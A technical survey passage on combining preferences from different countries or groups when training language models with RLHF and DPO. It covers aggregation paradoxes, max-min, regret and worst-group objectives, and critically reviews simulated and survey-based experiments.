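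Suppose answer X advises the user to take in their elderly mother, and answer Y advises finding her a care home. Three countries have 100 annotators each, and every annotator compares the two answers once.

| | Prefer X | Prefer Y | Reward gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 55 | 45 | 0.201 |
| Country 2 | 55 | 45 | 0.201 |
| Country 3 | 10 | 90 | −2.197 |
| All annotators | 120 | 180 | −0.405 |

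A Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap to each row, equal to the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers X. For country 1, the gap is $\log(55/45)$.

In the pooled data, X gets 40% of the choices, so Y wins. But if the developers count each country's majority as one vote, X wins two to one. This is the *referendum paradox*, in which most voters favour one option but most districts, and the representatives who follow them, favour the other. Hannu Nurmi discussed paradoxes of this kind in *Voting paradoxes and referenda* (1998). In the 2000 US presidential election, Al Gore won more votes than George W. Bush but lost in the Electoral College.

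The results differ because a majority vote by country ignores the size of each country's margin. X leads by 10 people in each of the first two countries and trails by 80 in the third, but each country counts once. The count by country is also easier to reverse, since only six annotators in country 1 would have to change their minds, compared with 31 for the pooled result. Even if a country were evenly divided, about 18% of samples of 100 people would include 55 or more who prefer X.

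Developers can introduce such a vote when they prepare the data, before they choose an objective. For a test on survey answers, Ramesh and colleagues labelled each country's most popular option as the winning answer and a randomly chosen alternative as the losing one. A 55% majority then produces the same label as a 90% majority. If the three countries supplied equal numbers of such labels, even a model trained with the pooled objective would predict that X wins 67% of the time.

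### Averaging the countries' rewards

Keeping the countries apart does not in itself favour X. With equal weights, the average of the three reward gaps is

$$\frac{0.201 + 0.201 - 2.197}{3} \approx -0.599$$

so Y wins by more than it does under pooling.

If opinion in each country stays the same, changing the number of annotators from one country can change which answer wins under pooling, but it doesn't change the average of the countries' rewards. Suppose country 3 has only 20 annotators, 2 of whom prefer X. X now gets 112 of the 220 choices, or 50.9%, and wins under pooling. The average of the countries' rewards stays at −0.599, because 10% of country 3 still prefers X. Pooling favours X whenever country 3 has fewer than 25 annotators.

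Weighting each country by its number of annotators doesn't reproduce pooling. With 20 annotators in country 3, the weighted average gap is −0.017, which still narrowly favours Y. Pooling averages the choice probabilities and then converts the result into a reward, while the weighted average converts each country's probability first. The conversion stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a country whose annotators strongly favour one answer has more influence on an average of rewards than on an average of probabilities.

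In the original example, an average gap of −0.599 corresponds to a 35% preference for X, compared with 40% in the pooled data. The variance correction that Shirali and colleagues add to DPO accounts for almost all of this difference. It predicts a pooled preference of 39.7% from the average gap and the variance of the countries' gaps, which is 1.28.

A large reward gap for a country doesn't have to mean that its people feel strongly. Each country's reward model pools the annotators within that country, so it can't distinguish strong preferences from widespread ones, just as a single model for everyone can't. Country 3 would have the same gap if 90 of its people only mildly preferred Y but never made errors. If nobody there preferred X, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and Y would win the average whatever people in the other countries preferred.

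### Where each country's zero lies

The max-min objective has a further difficulty. Let a group-blind policy give X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise. Country $g$ then gets an average reward of

$$V_g(p) = c_g + p\,d_g$$

where $c_g$ is its reward for Y and $d_g$ is its reward gap. Comparisons determine $d_g$ but not $c_g$, and the minimum, unlike the average, can't be maximized without knowing every $c_g$. Without a KL penalty, three ways of setting the zero give three different policies:

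- *Centre each country's rewards at zero.* Then $V_g = (p-\tfrac12)\,d_g$. If $p$ is above one half, country 3 falls below zero, and if it is below one half, countries 1 and 2 do. The policy that maximizes the minimum is a coin flip.
- *Set Y to zero in every country.* Then $V_g = p\,d_g$, and any use of X puts country 3 below zero. The policy always gives Y.
- *Set X to zero in every country.* Then $V_g = -(1-p)\,d_g$, and any use of Y puts countries 1 and 2 below zero. The policy always gives X.

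Each choice is an assumption about when countries are equally well off. For example, setting Y to zero assumes that a care home recommendation leaves all three countries equally satisfied. More comparisons between X and Y could not test that assumption.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' method, which group comes out lowest may depend on chance details of training, such as the reward models' starting weights, unless developers align the models.

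Developers could set each group's zero at the reward it gets from the reference policy. If that policy gives X with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$, then $V_g = (p-p_{\text{ref}})\,d_g$. When countries disagree about which of two answers is better, any move away from $p_{\text{ref}}$ puts some country below zero, so max-min training leaves the policy where it started. A model that gave X 90% of the time before training would still do so afterwards.

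Zhong and colleagues set the zero at each group's worst possible answer. If X and Y are the only answers, countries 1 and 2 each get $0.201p$ and country 3 gets $2.197(1-p)$. These are equal when

$$p = \frac{2.197}{2.197+0.201} \approx 0.92$$

so the policy gives X 92% of the time. Countries 1 and 2 have little to gain even from their preferred answer, and the rule compensates by giving it to them almost always. The Nash product with the same zero is proportional to $p^2(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 2/3$. It gives X its share of the countries, regardless of how large their gaps are.

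The worst answer is also hard to identify. Suppose the model could also insult the user, and every country values that answer 5 points below Y. With the insult as zero, Y is worth 5 to everyone, while X is worth 5.2 to the first two countries and 2.8 to the third. The max-min policy now always gives Y, so adding the insult as an option reduces the share of X from 92% to zero, even though the trained policy never gives the insult.

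Centring has a similar weakness. If the list of answers contains Y and a paraphrase of Y, the average reward moves towards Y, and the max-min share of X falls from a half to a third. Pooled reward models can also be sensitive to near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Near-copies then share weight between them, but developers must decide how to measure the distance between answers.

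### What a weighted sum avoids

Shirali and colleagues treat the missing constants as a reason to reject the minimum and the product. Their proof is short. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ list the rewards that the groups assign to two answers, and let $f$ combine such a list into one score. The ranking of answers must stay the same when each group adds its own constant, so the proof requires that the difference between two scores depend only on the difference between the two lists:

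$$f(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c}) - f(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}) = \psi(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ holds the groups' added constants, which can be any numbers. Setting $\mathbf{c}=-\mathbf{b}$ shows that $f$ and $\psi$ differ only by the fixed amount $f(\mathbf{0})$. Therefore $\psi(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})=\psi(\mathbf{a})+\psi(\mathbf{b})$, and if $f$ is continuous, only a weighted sum satisfies that equation. Keeping the same order is a weaker requirement than keeping the same differences. For example, the cube of a weighted sum also keeps the order, but it ranks answers exactly as the weighted sum does.

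Park and colleagues use a weaker axiom, which requires only that the ranking stay the same when everyone's reward rises by the *same* constant. The minimum meets this condition, since adding 5 to every reward adds 5 to the lowest. But separately trained reward models can each have a different constant, and the axiom doesn't require the ranking to stay the same when the constants differ.

A weighted sum needs a common unit but no zero point. With one reward model, the unit is harmless because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) therefore aims to recover users' average utility only up to a positive multiple. But when groups have separate reward models, the relative size of their units affects the result.

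Suppose tired annotators in countries 1 and 2 tossed a coin for four-fifths of their answers. Since 55% of all their answers favoured X, 75% of the remaining answers must have favoured X. The reward gap in each of these countries would then be $\log 3$, or 1.099, instead of 0.201. Two such gaps cancel country 3's gap of $-\log 9$, so the average is a tie. With slightly more coin tossing, X would win. Nobody could detect the coin tossing from the comparisons alone.

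### Regret and loss

One way to avoid choosing a zero is to measure how far each group falls short of its own best result. This shortfall is the group's regret. Without a KL penalty, countries 1 and 2 each have a regret of $0.201(1-p)$, and country 3 has a regret of $2.197p$. Adding a constant to a country's rewards raises its result and its best result equally, so the constant cancels. The largest regret is smallest when

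$$p = \frac{0.201}{0.201+2.197} \approx 0.08$$

so the policy gives X about 8% of the time, and every country has a regret of 0.18. With the worst answer as zero the share was 92%, because that rule equalizes what the countries gain. Minimizing the largest regret equalizes what they lose, so it protects the country that has more to lose.

This does not contradict the proof that only a weighted sum works. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count also gives the same ranking whatever the constants are, and that their proof does not cover it because its score for one answer depends on the rewards of other answers. The proof does not cover regret for the same reason, since regret depends on each group's best answer. The drawback is that an unused answer can change the choice between the others. Suppose country 1 values a third answer, Z, 3 points above X, while the other two countries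 value it 5 points below Y. Country 1's regret is now 3 under X and 3.2 under Y, the largest of any country's in both cases. If the policy has to give a single answer, the best choice switches from Y to X, even though Z is not chosen itself because its largest regret is 5.2.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis developed a version of DPO that, according to Shirali and colleagues, infers user types and minimizes a worst-case regret across them.

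Worst-group loss measures something else again, namely how badly the model predicts a group's choices. If the modelled preference for X is $q$, country $g$'s loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_g(q) = -P_g\log q-(1-P_g)\log(1-q)$$

where $P_g$ is the share of its annotators who prefer X. At $q=0.5$ every country has a loss of 0.693. A lower $q$ raises the loss in countries 1 and 2, and a higher $q$ raises it in country 3, so 50% minimizes the worst-group loss.

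For fixed group weights, the best modelled preference is the weighted average of the countries' shares. If $w$ is the combined weight of countries 1 and 2, a modelled preference of 0.50 requires $0.55w+0.10(1-w)=0.50$, so $w=0.89$. These two divided countries get 89% of the weight because their choices are the hardest to predict. Even a model made for them alone would have a loss of 0.688, barely better than tossing a coin, while a model made for country 3 could reach 0.325. Ramesh and colleagues also note that groups whose answers are far apart in reward are typically easier to learn.

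A lower worst-group loss can therefore mean a higher regret. Pooled training leaves countries 1 and 2 with a loss of 0.734, and the worst-group objective lowers the worst loss by 0.04. But a policy that gives X half the time leaves country 3 with a regret of 1.10. Without a KL penalty, pooling recommends always giving Y, which would leave no country with a regret above 0.20. Ramesh and colleagues report both kinds of measure in their simulated tests, using the largest validation loss and a "max reward error". To calculate the max reward error, they average how much less reward the model's top-ranked answer earns than the best answer within each group, then take the largest group average.

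Developers could also subtract each group's lowest possible loss before taking the maximum, so that a group no longer gets more weight just because its preferences are hard to predict. In the example, this gives a modelled preference of 31% for X. That is closer to the pooled figure of 40% than to the 8% that minimizes the largest regret, because the adjusted objective still measures prediction error rather than lost reward.

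### A weaker KL penalty magnifies the differences

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer and training includes a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. The pooled policy then gives X with probability $\sigma(-0.405/\beta)$. With $\beta=1$ this is 40%, the same as the share of annotators who prefer X. With $\beta=0.1$ it falls to 1.7%, the same 58-to-1 ratio as in the earlier case of a 60% majority.

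Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor in the reward model. For example, cutting country 3's sample from 100 annotators to 20 raises the pooled share of X from 40% to 51% when $\beta=1$, but from 1.7% to 59% when $\beta=0.1$.

The penalty affects the other objectives as follows. The figures are the share of X under a group-blind policy, with 100 annotators in each country:

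| Objective | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 40% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Equal-weight average of rewards | 35% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Max-min, rewards centred at zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min, Y at zero | 10% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Max-min, X at zero | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| Max-min, worse answer at zero | 55% | 88% | 92% |
| Smallest largest regret | 29% | 9% | 8% |
| Worst-group loss | 50% | 50% | not defined |

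When there is a penalty, the regret in the table is the alignment gap that Chakraborty and colleagues use, which includes the KL term. Worst-group loss has no entry in the last column because the DPO loss needs a positive $\beta$.

The max-min rows show that the penalty does not remove the zero-point problem. With Y at zero, country 3 is always the lowest, so the policy is the same as if it were trained on country 3 alone. With X at zero, the policy is the one countries 1 and 2 would choose for themselves. By choosing the zero point, the developer in effect decides which countries' annotators determine the policy.

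As the penalty weakens, the pooled objective and the average objective move towards giving only one answer, while minimizing the largest regret leads to a fixed mixture of answers. A mixture gives every country something on average, but each user receives only one answer. Under the regret rule, about one user in twelve would get the advice that 90% of country 3 rejects.

### When the objectives agree

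The objectives choose the same answer if every group has the same favourite. That answer gives every group its highest reward, so it maximises both the average and the minimum, whatever constants the reward models contain. It also reduces every group's regret to zero. Pooling ranks the favourite first too if each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, the developers draw pairs in the same way for every group, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

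When every group prefers the same answer, pooled and group-wise training with a KL penalty both make that answer more likely, but the size of the increase can differ. If 90%, 90% and 60% of people in the three countries prefer X, and $\beta=1$, the pooled policy gives X 80% of the time and the policy trained on the worst-group loss gives it 60% of the time. The max-min policy gives X 60% of the time if Y's reward is set to zero, and 90% if X's reward is set to zero instead.

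The objectives also agree if the groups have identical reward gaps, because what is best for one group is then best for all. When the gaps are merely similar, pooling and a size-weighted average lead to nearly the same policy, since the variance correction is small. Max-min can still differ from both if opinion is close to an even split. If 52%, 52% and 47% of people in three countries prefer X, pooling narrowly favours X, but the max-min policy is still a coin flip when rewards are centred and always gives Y when Y's reward is set to zero. The choice matters less here because no answer leaves any country with a regret above 0.12.

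More data won't make the objectives agree. Zhong and colleagues find that the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian versions of their method learn at the same statistical rate. They conclude that the choice between them mainly affects which social criterion is used, rather than how hard the rewards are to learn. By the splitting argument for group-conditioned policies, telling the policy the user's country helps more than adding data.

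Some facts about groups arguably shouldn't affect the result. A group might supply more annotators with the same mix of opinions, a developer might divide it into two identical halves, or its reward model might contain a different constant. With unlimited data, the objectives respond to these changes as follows:

| Objective | Group supplies more annotators | Group splits into identical halves | Constant added to group's rewards |
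|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Changes | No change | No change |
| Majority of country majorities | No change | Changes | No change |
| Equal-weight average of rewards | No change | Changes | No change |
| Size-weighted average of rewards | Changes | No change | No change |
| Minimum of rewards | No change | No change | Changes |
| Product of rewards | No change | Changes | Changes |
| Largest regret | No change | No change | No change |
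| Worst-group loss | No change | No change | No change |

"Changes" means that the objective can, but need not, lead to a different policy. Splitting country 3 in half turns the two-to-one result for X into a tie. Under the equal-weight average, dividing countries 1 and 2 into a total of eleven regions, each with the same opinions as before, would switch the winner from Y to X. Equal weights therefore give considerable power to whoever defines the groups. For the minimum and the product, a fixed rule such as setting the worst answer to zero would remove the effect of the constants, but the result would then depend on which answers count as possible.

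None of the three changes affects the largest regret or the worst-group loss, but in the example minimising the first gives X a share of 8% and minimising the second gives it 50%. A change of unit that tripled the rewards of countries 1 and 2 would raise X's share under the regret rule from 8% to 22%, but would not affect the worst-group loss, which depends only on the choices. In real samples, splitting a group can affect both. Suppose country 1's sample were split into two halves of 50, with 30 of its 55 supporters of X in one half and 25 in the other. The first half would seem to favour X, with 60% support, and the second would seem evenly divided. A rule based on the worst-off group would treat this chance difference as real.

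## Experiments with simulated groups

The three-country example defines everyone's preferences, so they are known with certainty. Researchers can get the same certainty in an experiment by simulating the annotators, which lets them check whether the trained model gives each group what it wants. Chakraborty and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues published such tests in 2024, using either language models that were small even by that year's standards or no language model at all. Wang and colleagues followed in 2025 and Brodkey and colleagues in 2026.

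### Positive reviews and short reviews

In their smaller test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews using preferences from two simulated groups of annotators. The majority group, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, always chose the review that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive. The minority group always chose the shorter review. The pooled model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

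The conflict between these groups is mild, because the majority doesn't care about length and the minority doesn't care about sentiment. A short positive review satisfies both. Suppose that reviews are either positive or negative and either short or long, and that annotators choose at random between reviews that are equal on the quality they care about. In the pooled data, a short positive review then beats a long positive one 60% of the time, a short negative one 90% of the time and a long negative one every time. The short positive review has the highest Borda count, so a pooled reward model with enough data and flexibility would rank it first.

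The voting rule alone therefore can't explain the pooled model's long reviews. A more likely cause is that the pooled data reward brevity only weakly. The shorter of two equally positive reviews wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4, while a positive review wins 90% of the time against a less positive one of equal length, a gap of 2.2. Training with a KL penalty will optimize for the larger reward first, and errors in the reward model can easily obscure the smaller one. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this problem by using a separate reward model for brevity.

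Wang and colleagues repeated the task with a newer model, Llama 3.2-3B. They divided the data into one subset that favoured positive reviews and another that favoured short ones, then trained a single reward model on both. On 400 test prompts, the resulting policy neglected sentiment, whereas the earlier one had neglected brevity. Differences in the model, the data or the training could each explain the reversal, so the two tests don't show that the smaller group's preference is always neglected.

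The paper's own method, mixing preference optimization, balanced the two aims by weighting the sentiment policy at 39% and the brevity policy at 61%. None of the fixed weights tested as a check, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, achieved a better max-min result than the learned weight.

### Annotators with opposite tastes

Chakraborty and colleagues used more direct conflicts in their larger test, with Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators, following one of two opposing instructions in each of three datasets:

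- *Difficulty:* choose an answer that a primary-school pupil could easily understand, or one that only a PhD student in the field could.
- *Length:* choose a concise answer, or a very informative one that leaves out no background.
- *Tone:* choose a friendly and funny answer, or an unfriendly one.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing, who all shared one instruction. With two reward models, the clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF had placed every user in the correct group after four rounds.

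The researchers then trained single reward models on the difficulty dataset, varying how many users came from each group. The table gives the share of test comparisons that each model predicted correctly:

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

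Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices came when the ratio of group sizes went from 1:1 to 2:1. At 2:1, the model already predicted those choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. This fits the theory, because when two groups always disagree about a pair, the larger one wins the pooled vote whether it is twice or ten times the size. Between 1:1 and 10:1, accuracy fell by 28 points for the minority and rose by about 5 for the majority.

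The balanced result also shows that the two groups often agreed. When the groups disagree on a pair, a single reward model matches only one of them, so its average accuracy on that pair is 50%. It can average 68.6% overall only if the groups agree on some pairs, and if they judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them. Even with opposing instructions, GPT-4 probably preferred the same answer when one was clearly better written or more accurate.

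Next, the researchers trained policies and compared their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. GPT-4 judged the answers by each group's preferences. These are the win rates, in per cent, with the minority second in each pair:

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
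| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than pooling. In each dataset, only one pooled model did better than MaxMin-RLHF for the majority, by about a point at most.

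However, the MaxMin-RLHF results are not directly comparable with those of the skewed pooled models. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users as evenly divided when they train the two reward models, and they report one MaxMin-RLHF result per dataset. The gap at 10:1 may therefore reflect the mix of users as well as the objective. The test also doesn't show whether the clustering step would find a minority that made up one user in eleven.

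The fairer comparison is with balanced pooling, which MaxMin-RLHF beat for both groups in all three datasets. But the average lead was less than 3 points, and the largest was 8. With 50 independent judgements, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. Using the same prompts for both methods reduces this uncertainty somewhat. Leading in all six comparisons is also some evidence of an advantage, though the two results in each dataset come from the same pair of trained models. On balance, the test provides stronger evidence that skewed pooling harms a minority than that max-min outperforms balanced pooling.

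A further weakness is that GPT-4 both supplied the training preferences and scored the results, so a policy could do well by producing answers that GPT-4 rates as friendly or expert. The win rates also mix general quality with the preference being tested. MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model on both friendliness and unfriendliness, though one answer can't be both. Some of its gain probably came from improvements that GPT-4 scores higher under either instruction.

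### Leaving out a preference

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows what can happen when training omits a preference altogether. In their test with helpful, harmless and humorous answers, they removed one of the three specialist policies at a time and mixed the remaining two. They measured rewards in standard deviations above or below the average for the untuned reference model:

| Policies in the mixture | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
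|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Without the helpful policy | −0.11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Without the harmless policy | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Without the humorous policy | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

Each time, training for the other two qualities made the answers slightly worse on the omitted one than those of the reference model, which had no preference training. A max-min rule protects only the preferences that developers include in the minimum, so a group missing from the data can also end up worse off than with the reference model.

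The table comes from the setting with the stronger KL penalty, where the harmless policy beat the reference model on humour only 37% of the time. The mixture therefore needed the humorous policy, which it had barely used with the weaker penalty. Whether one group's preferences can substitute for another's may depend on the training settings as well as the groups.

### Groups defined by a formula

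Ramesh and colleagues tested group-robust preference optimization in simulations without text. Each prompt was a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the policy chose one of eight actions. The reward of an action was a weighted sum of four features. The researchers generated 300 comparisons from two groups, and the policy had to learn one set of four weights for both.

The experiments compared group-robust preference optimization with ordinary pooled training and with *importance weighting*, which divides each comparison's loss by the size of its group. When one group supplies 80% of the comparisons and the other 20%, each comparison from the smaller group counts four times as much as one from the larger group. These weights stay fixed during training, unlike those in group-robust preference optimization.

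There were three scenarios. In two of them, the groups also compared different kinds of pairs, which made one group's preferences easier to learn. Averaged over 20 runs, the results for the worst-off group were:

| Scenario | Importance weighting alone | Group-robust preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal sizes, similar pairs | Close to the group-robust result | Slightly better than importance weighting |
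| Equal sizes, different pairs | No effect, since the weights are equal | Better than pooled training |
| Unequal sizes, different pairs | Corrected only for size | Clearly better than both alternatives |

This pattern is expected from the algorithm's design. If a group does badly only because it supplied little data, a fixed correction for group size is nearly enough. Adaptive weights help more when the group's preferences are also harder to learn.

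In this main version of the test, however, the groups agree about which action is best. For each number in the prompt, the first group has features $(a, b)$ and true weights $(1, 3)$, while the second has features $(b, a)$ and true weights $(3, 1)$, so both rewards equal $a + 3b$. The conflict arises only because the policy must use the same weights for features listed in a different order. Using the first group's order for everyone would have removed it. The test is therefore about sharing a small model between two ways of encoding the same preferences, rather than choosing between people who want different things.

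Ramesh and colleagues also tested groups that really disagreed, with the same features but different true weights. The policy could not tell the groups apart. When the groups compared different kinds of pairs, the DPO form of the method had the lowest worst-group reward error of all the methods. The squared-loss form, GR-IPO, reduced the worst-group loss but had a higher worst-group reward error than ordinary IPO.

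The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Another possible reason is that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better result for the group, as in the three-country example. GR-IPO would have looked like an improvement if the evaluation had reported only the loss.

### Sixteen personas rating six answers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF, their method for overlapping groups, on answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" They wrote sixteen persona descriptions that combined age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated six fixed answers as each persona. The researchers then built each simulated respondent by combining one rating per answer, drawn separately from the same persona.

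The researchers set aside about 10% of these respondents and used them to choose the groups, including some whose preferences differed from the average. This left 1,497 respondents. In each run, nine-tenths of them supplied one comparison each, and the researchers used the other tenth's ratings to measure welfare. They repeated the ten-fold split ten times, with 50 training runs per split.

The table below gives the highest distortion in any group, measured against that group's best fixed distribution of answers. The researchers tested respondents who always chose the answer they rated higher, and respondents who made errors according to the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness of 4:

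| Method | Uses groups | No errors | Sharpness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | Yes | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | No | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Nash learning | No | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Untrained reference policy | No | 1.74 | Unchanged |

A distortion of 1.07 means that the worst-off group got about 93% of its benchmark welfare, compared with about 74% under Nash learning. The theoretical bound on GLHF's distortion is not finite when people make no errors, so the theory does not guarantee its good result there. The reference policy did badly partly because it chose all six answers equally often, including two that were factually wrong.

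Besides using the groups, GLHF had one other advantage over Nash learning. It drew one answer in each pair from its current policy, while Nash learning compared random pairs. When GLHF also used random pairs, its worst-group distortion at a sharpness of 4 rose only to 1.10, compared with 1.32 for Nash learning, so most of the improvement came from using the groups. The pooled version of GLHF supports this conclusion, since it uses the same learning procedure as the full method but did about as badly as Nash learning.

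The way the researchers built the respondents favours a method that uses groups. They drew the six ratings separately, so differences between respondents with the same persona were random. A respondent who gave one technical answer an unusually high rating was no more likely than others with that persona to like another technical answer. Real people of the same age, education and background can have lasting differences in taste, which a group-conditioned policy would miss. The study also covers only one question, and the researchers trained no language model, because the policy only chose among six existing answers.

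### How much depends on distinct groups

These experiments are useful checks on the algorithms. If MaxMin-RLHF had failed to separate users who followed opposite instructions, or if giving GLHF the personas had not improved its results, there would be little reason to try either method on people. But the experimenters decided how much the groups would differ, so the results can't show that real groups differ as much.

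A calculation shows how quickly the clustering step gets harder. Suppose two groups favour opposite answers and a share $q$ of each group's choices follows its majority. Even if both reward models are already correct, each comparison raises the log-odds of an annotator's true group by an average of only

$$(2q-1)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

At $q = 0.9$ this is 1.76, so about two comparisons per annotator give odds of 38 to 1. At $q = 0.55$ it is 0.02, and the same odds take about 180 comparisons per annotator. Perfect clustering after four rounds is therefore unsurprising when all members of a group follow the same instruction, and it gives little evidence of how well clustering would work for annotators whose groups differ only slightly.

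Knowing the groups in advance removes the clustering problem, but the possible gain still shrinks as the majorities get smaller. In the earlier case of two equally common countries with 80% majorities, naming the country raised the share of users who got the advice they prefer from 50% to 80%. With 55% majorities, even a perfect algorithm would raise that share only to 55%.

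## Training on real people's answers grouped by country or demographic

Simulations can't show how far real groups disagree, so researchers have also tested training and selection methods on national survey answers, ratings of chatbot replies and, in one case, ratings of coffee. Only some of these tests include the user's group in the policy's input, and few measure whether people like what they receive.

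### Predicting survey answers in five countries

Ramesh and colleagues tested GR-IPO, the squared-loss form of group-robust preference optimization, on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus and co-authors released in 2023. It contains 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on topics such as politics, technology and religion, and gives the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option. The test used 712 questions for Japan, 572 for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India and 309 for China.

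The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country, so the policy was group-conditioned. The prompt listed the options by letter, and the model had to reply with one letter. The baseline, ordinary IPO, used the same prompts, so the only intended difference between the two methods was GR-IPO's group weights.

The training labels always marked each country's most popular option as the preferred one, so they left out the dataset's information about how divided each country was. If opinion split 35%, 33% and 32%, the first option was preferred every time, although 65% of respondents had chosen another. This reduced each country's opinions to a plurality winner before training began, which is the first step of the referendum paradox.

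The choice of loss could not restore the lost information. IPO's target of $(2P-1)/(2\beta)$ depends on $P$, the share of comparisons that an answer wins, and the researchers used $\beta = 0.01$. On a question with two options and a 55–45 split, labels matching the respondents' choices would have given a target of 5. With the plurality labels, $P$ is always 1, so the target is always 50. These labels push the model towards certainty about the most popular answer, although Ramesh and colleagues describe their goal as matching each country's distribution of answers.

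Averaged over five training runs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO and higher accuracy in the worst-off country. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the model ranked the winning option above the losing one. The gap between the best and worst countries' losses was also smaller with GR-IPO.

During training, the weights rose for the second and fifth groups, which already had the lowest accuracy before preference training started, and fell for the other three. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the original Gemma model performed poorly on these two groups, since supervised fine-tuning had shown no discrepancies between groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, the two are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so a simple correction for group size would have wrongly lowered its weight.

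The splitting argument implies that the weights should make no difference when a model can fit each country separately. The improvement suggests that this small model could not, at least in the few hours each run lasted. But the two methods were also tuned differently. GR-IPO used twice IPO's learning rate and lowered it when the worst group's loss stopped improving, whereas IPO's schedule followed the average loss. Some of GR-IPO's advantage on the worst group may come from this schedule rather than the weights.

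The test sets were also small. The researchers held out a tenth of each country's questions for testing, about 31 for China, so one question there changes the accuracy by three percentage points. Loss and accuracy both measure how well the model predicts each country's most common answer, and nobody in the five countries judged the model's answers.

### Four rules for one shared policy

The combining rule should matter more when a single policy must serve every country. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared four rules on the same survey data, treating each available country as a group. Their setup is *federated*, meaning each group keeps its own data. A central server sends the language model's responses to the groups, each group returns a reward, and the server combines the rewards and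 updates the model with proximal policy optimization.

The model was a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Its prompts contained a question and the answer options but no country, so the policy was group-blind. In one task the model estimated how strongly "a typical group" would favour each option, and in the other it ranked the options by popularity.

For each country, a small model predicted how respondents divide among the options, and the reward was higher when the language model's output was closer to this prediction. The target therefore includes minority opinions, which GR-IPO's labels leave out. But the scores measure reward rather than human approval, and they depend on how well the small models predict each country's answers.

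The first three rules take the average, the minimum or the maximum of the countries' rewards on each question. The fourth, which Srewa and colleagues designed, gives more weight to countries that have scored poorly so far. A country whose past score is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. However, this adaptive rule switches to a plain average whenever a fairness index reaches 0.9. For one question, the index is

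$$\frac{1}{1+(s/m)^2}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the countries' rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. It equals one when all countries get the same reward. If half of the countries get a reward of 1 and half get 0.5, the index is exactly 0.9, so the adaptive rule would treat this policy as fair enough to need no correction.

In the estimation task, the index was usually so high that the adaptive rule made little adjustment. When the reward was cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of percentages point in the same direction, the adaptive and average rules had the same rank correlations with the countries' own orderings, 0.28 on average and 0.19 for the worst-served country. The minimum rule did slightly better, with 0.34 and 0.21.

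The ranking task separated the rules more clearly. One of its rewards, which the researchers call a Borda reward, gives points for each option in the right place, with more points for higher places. With four options, a correct first place earns 4 of the 10 available points, and a random ranking earns 2.5 on average. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 1 for models trained with this reward:

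| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | **0.95** | **0.61** | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | **0.47** |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

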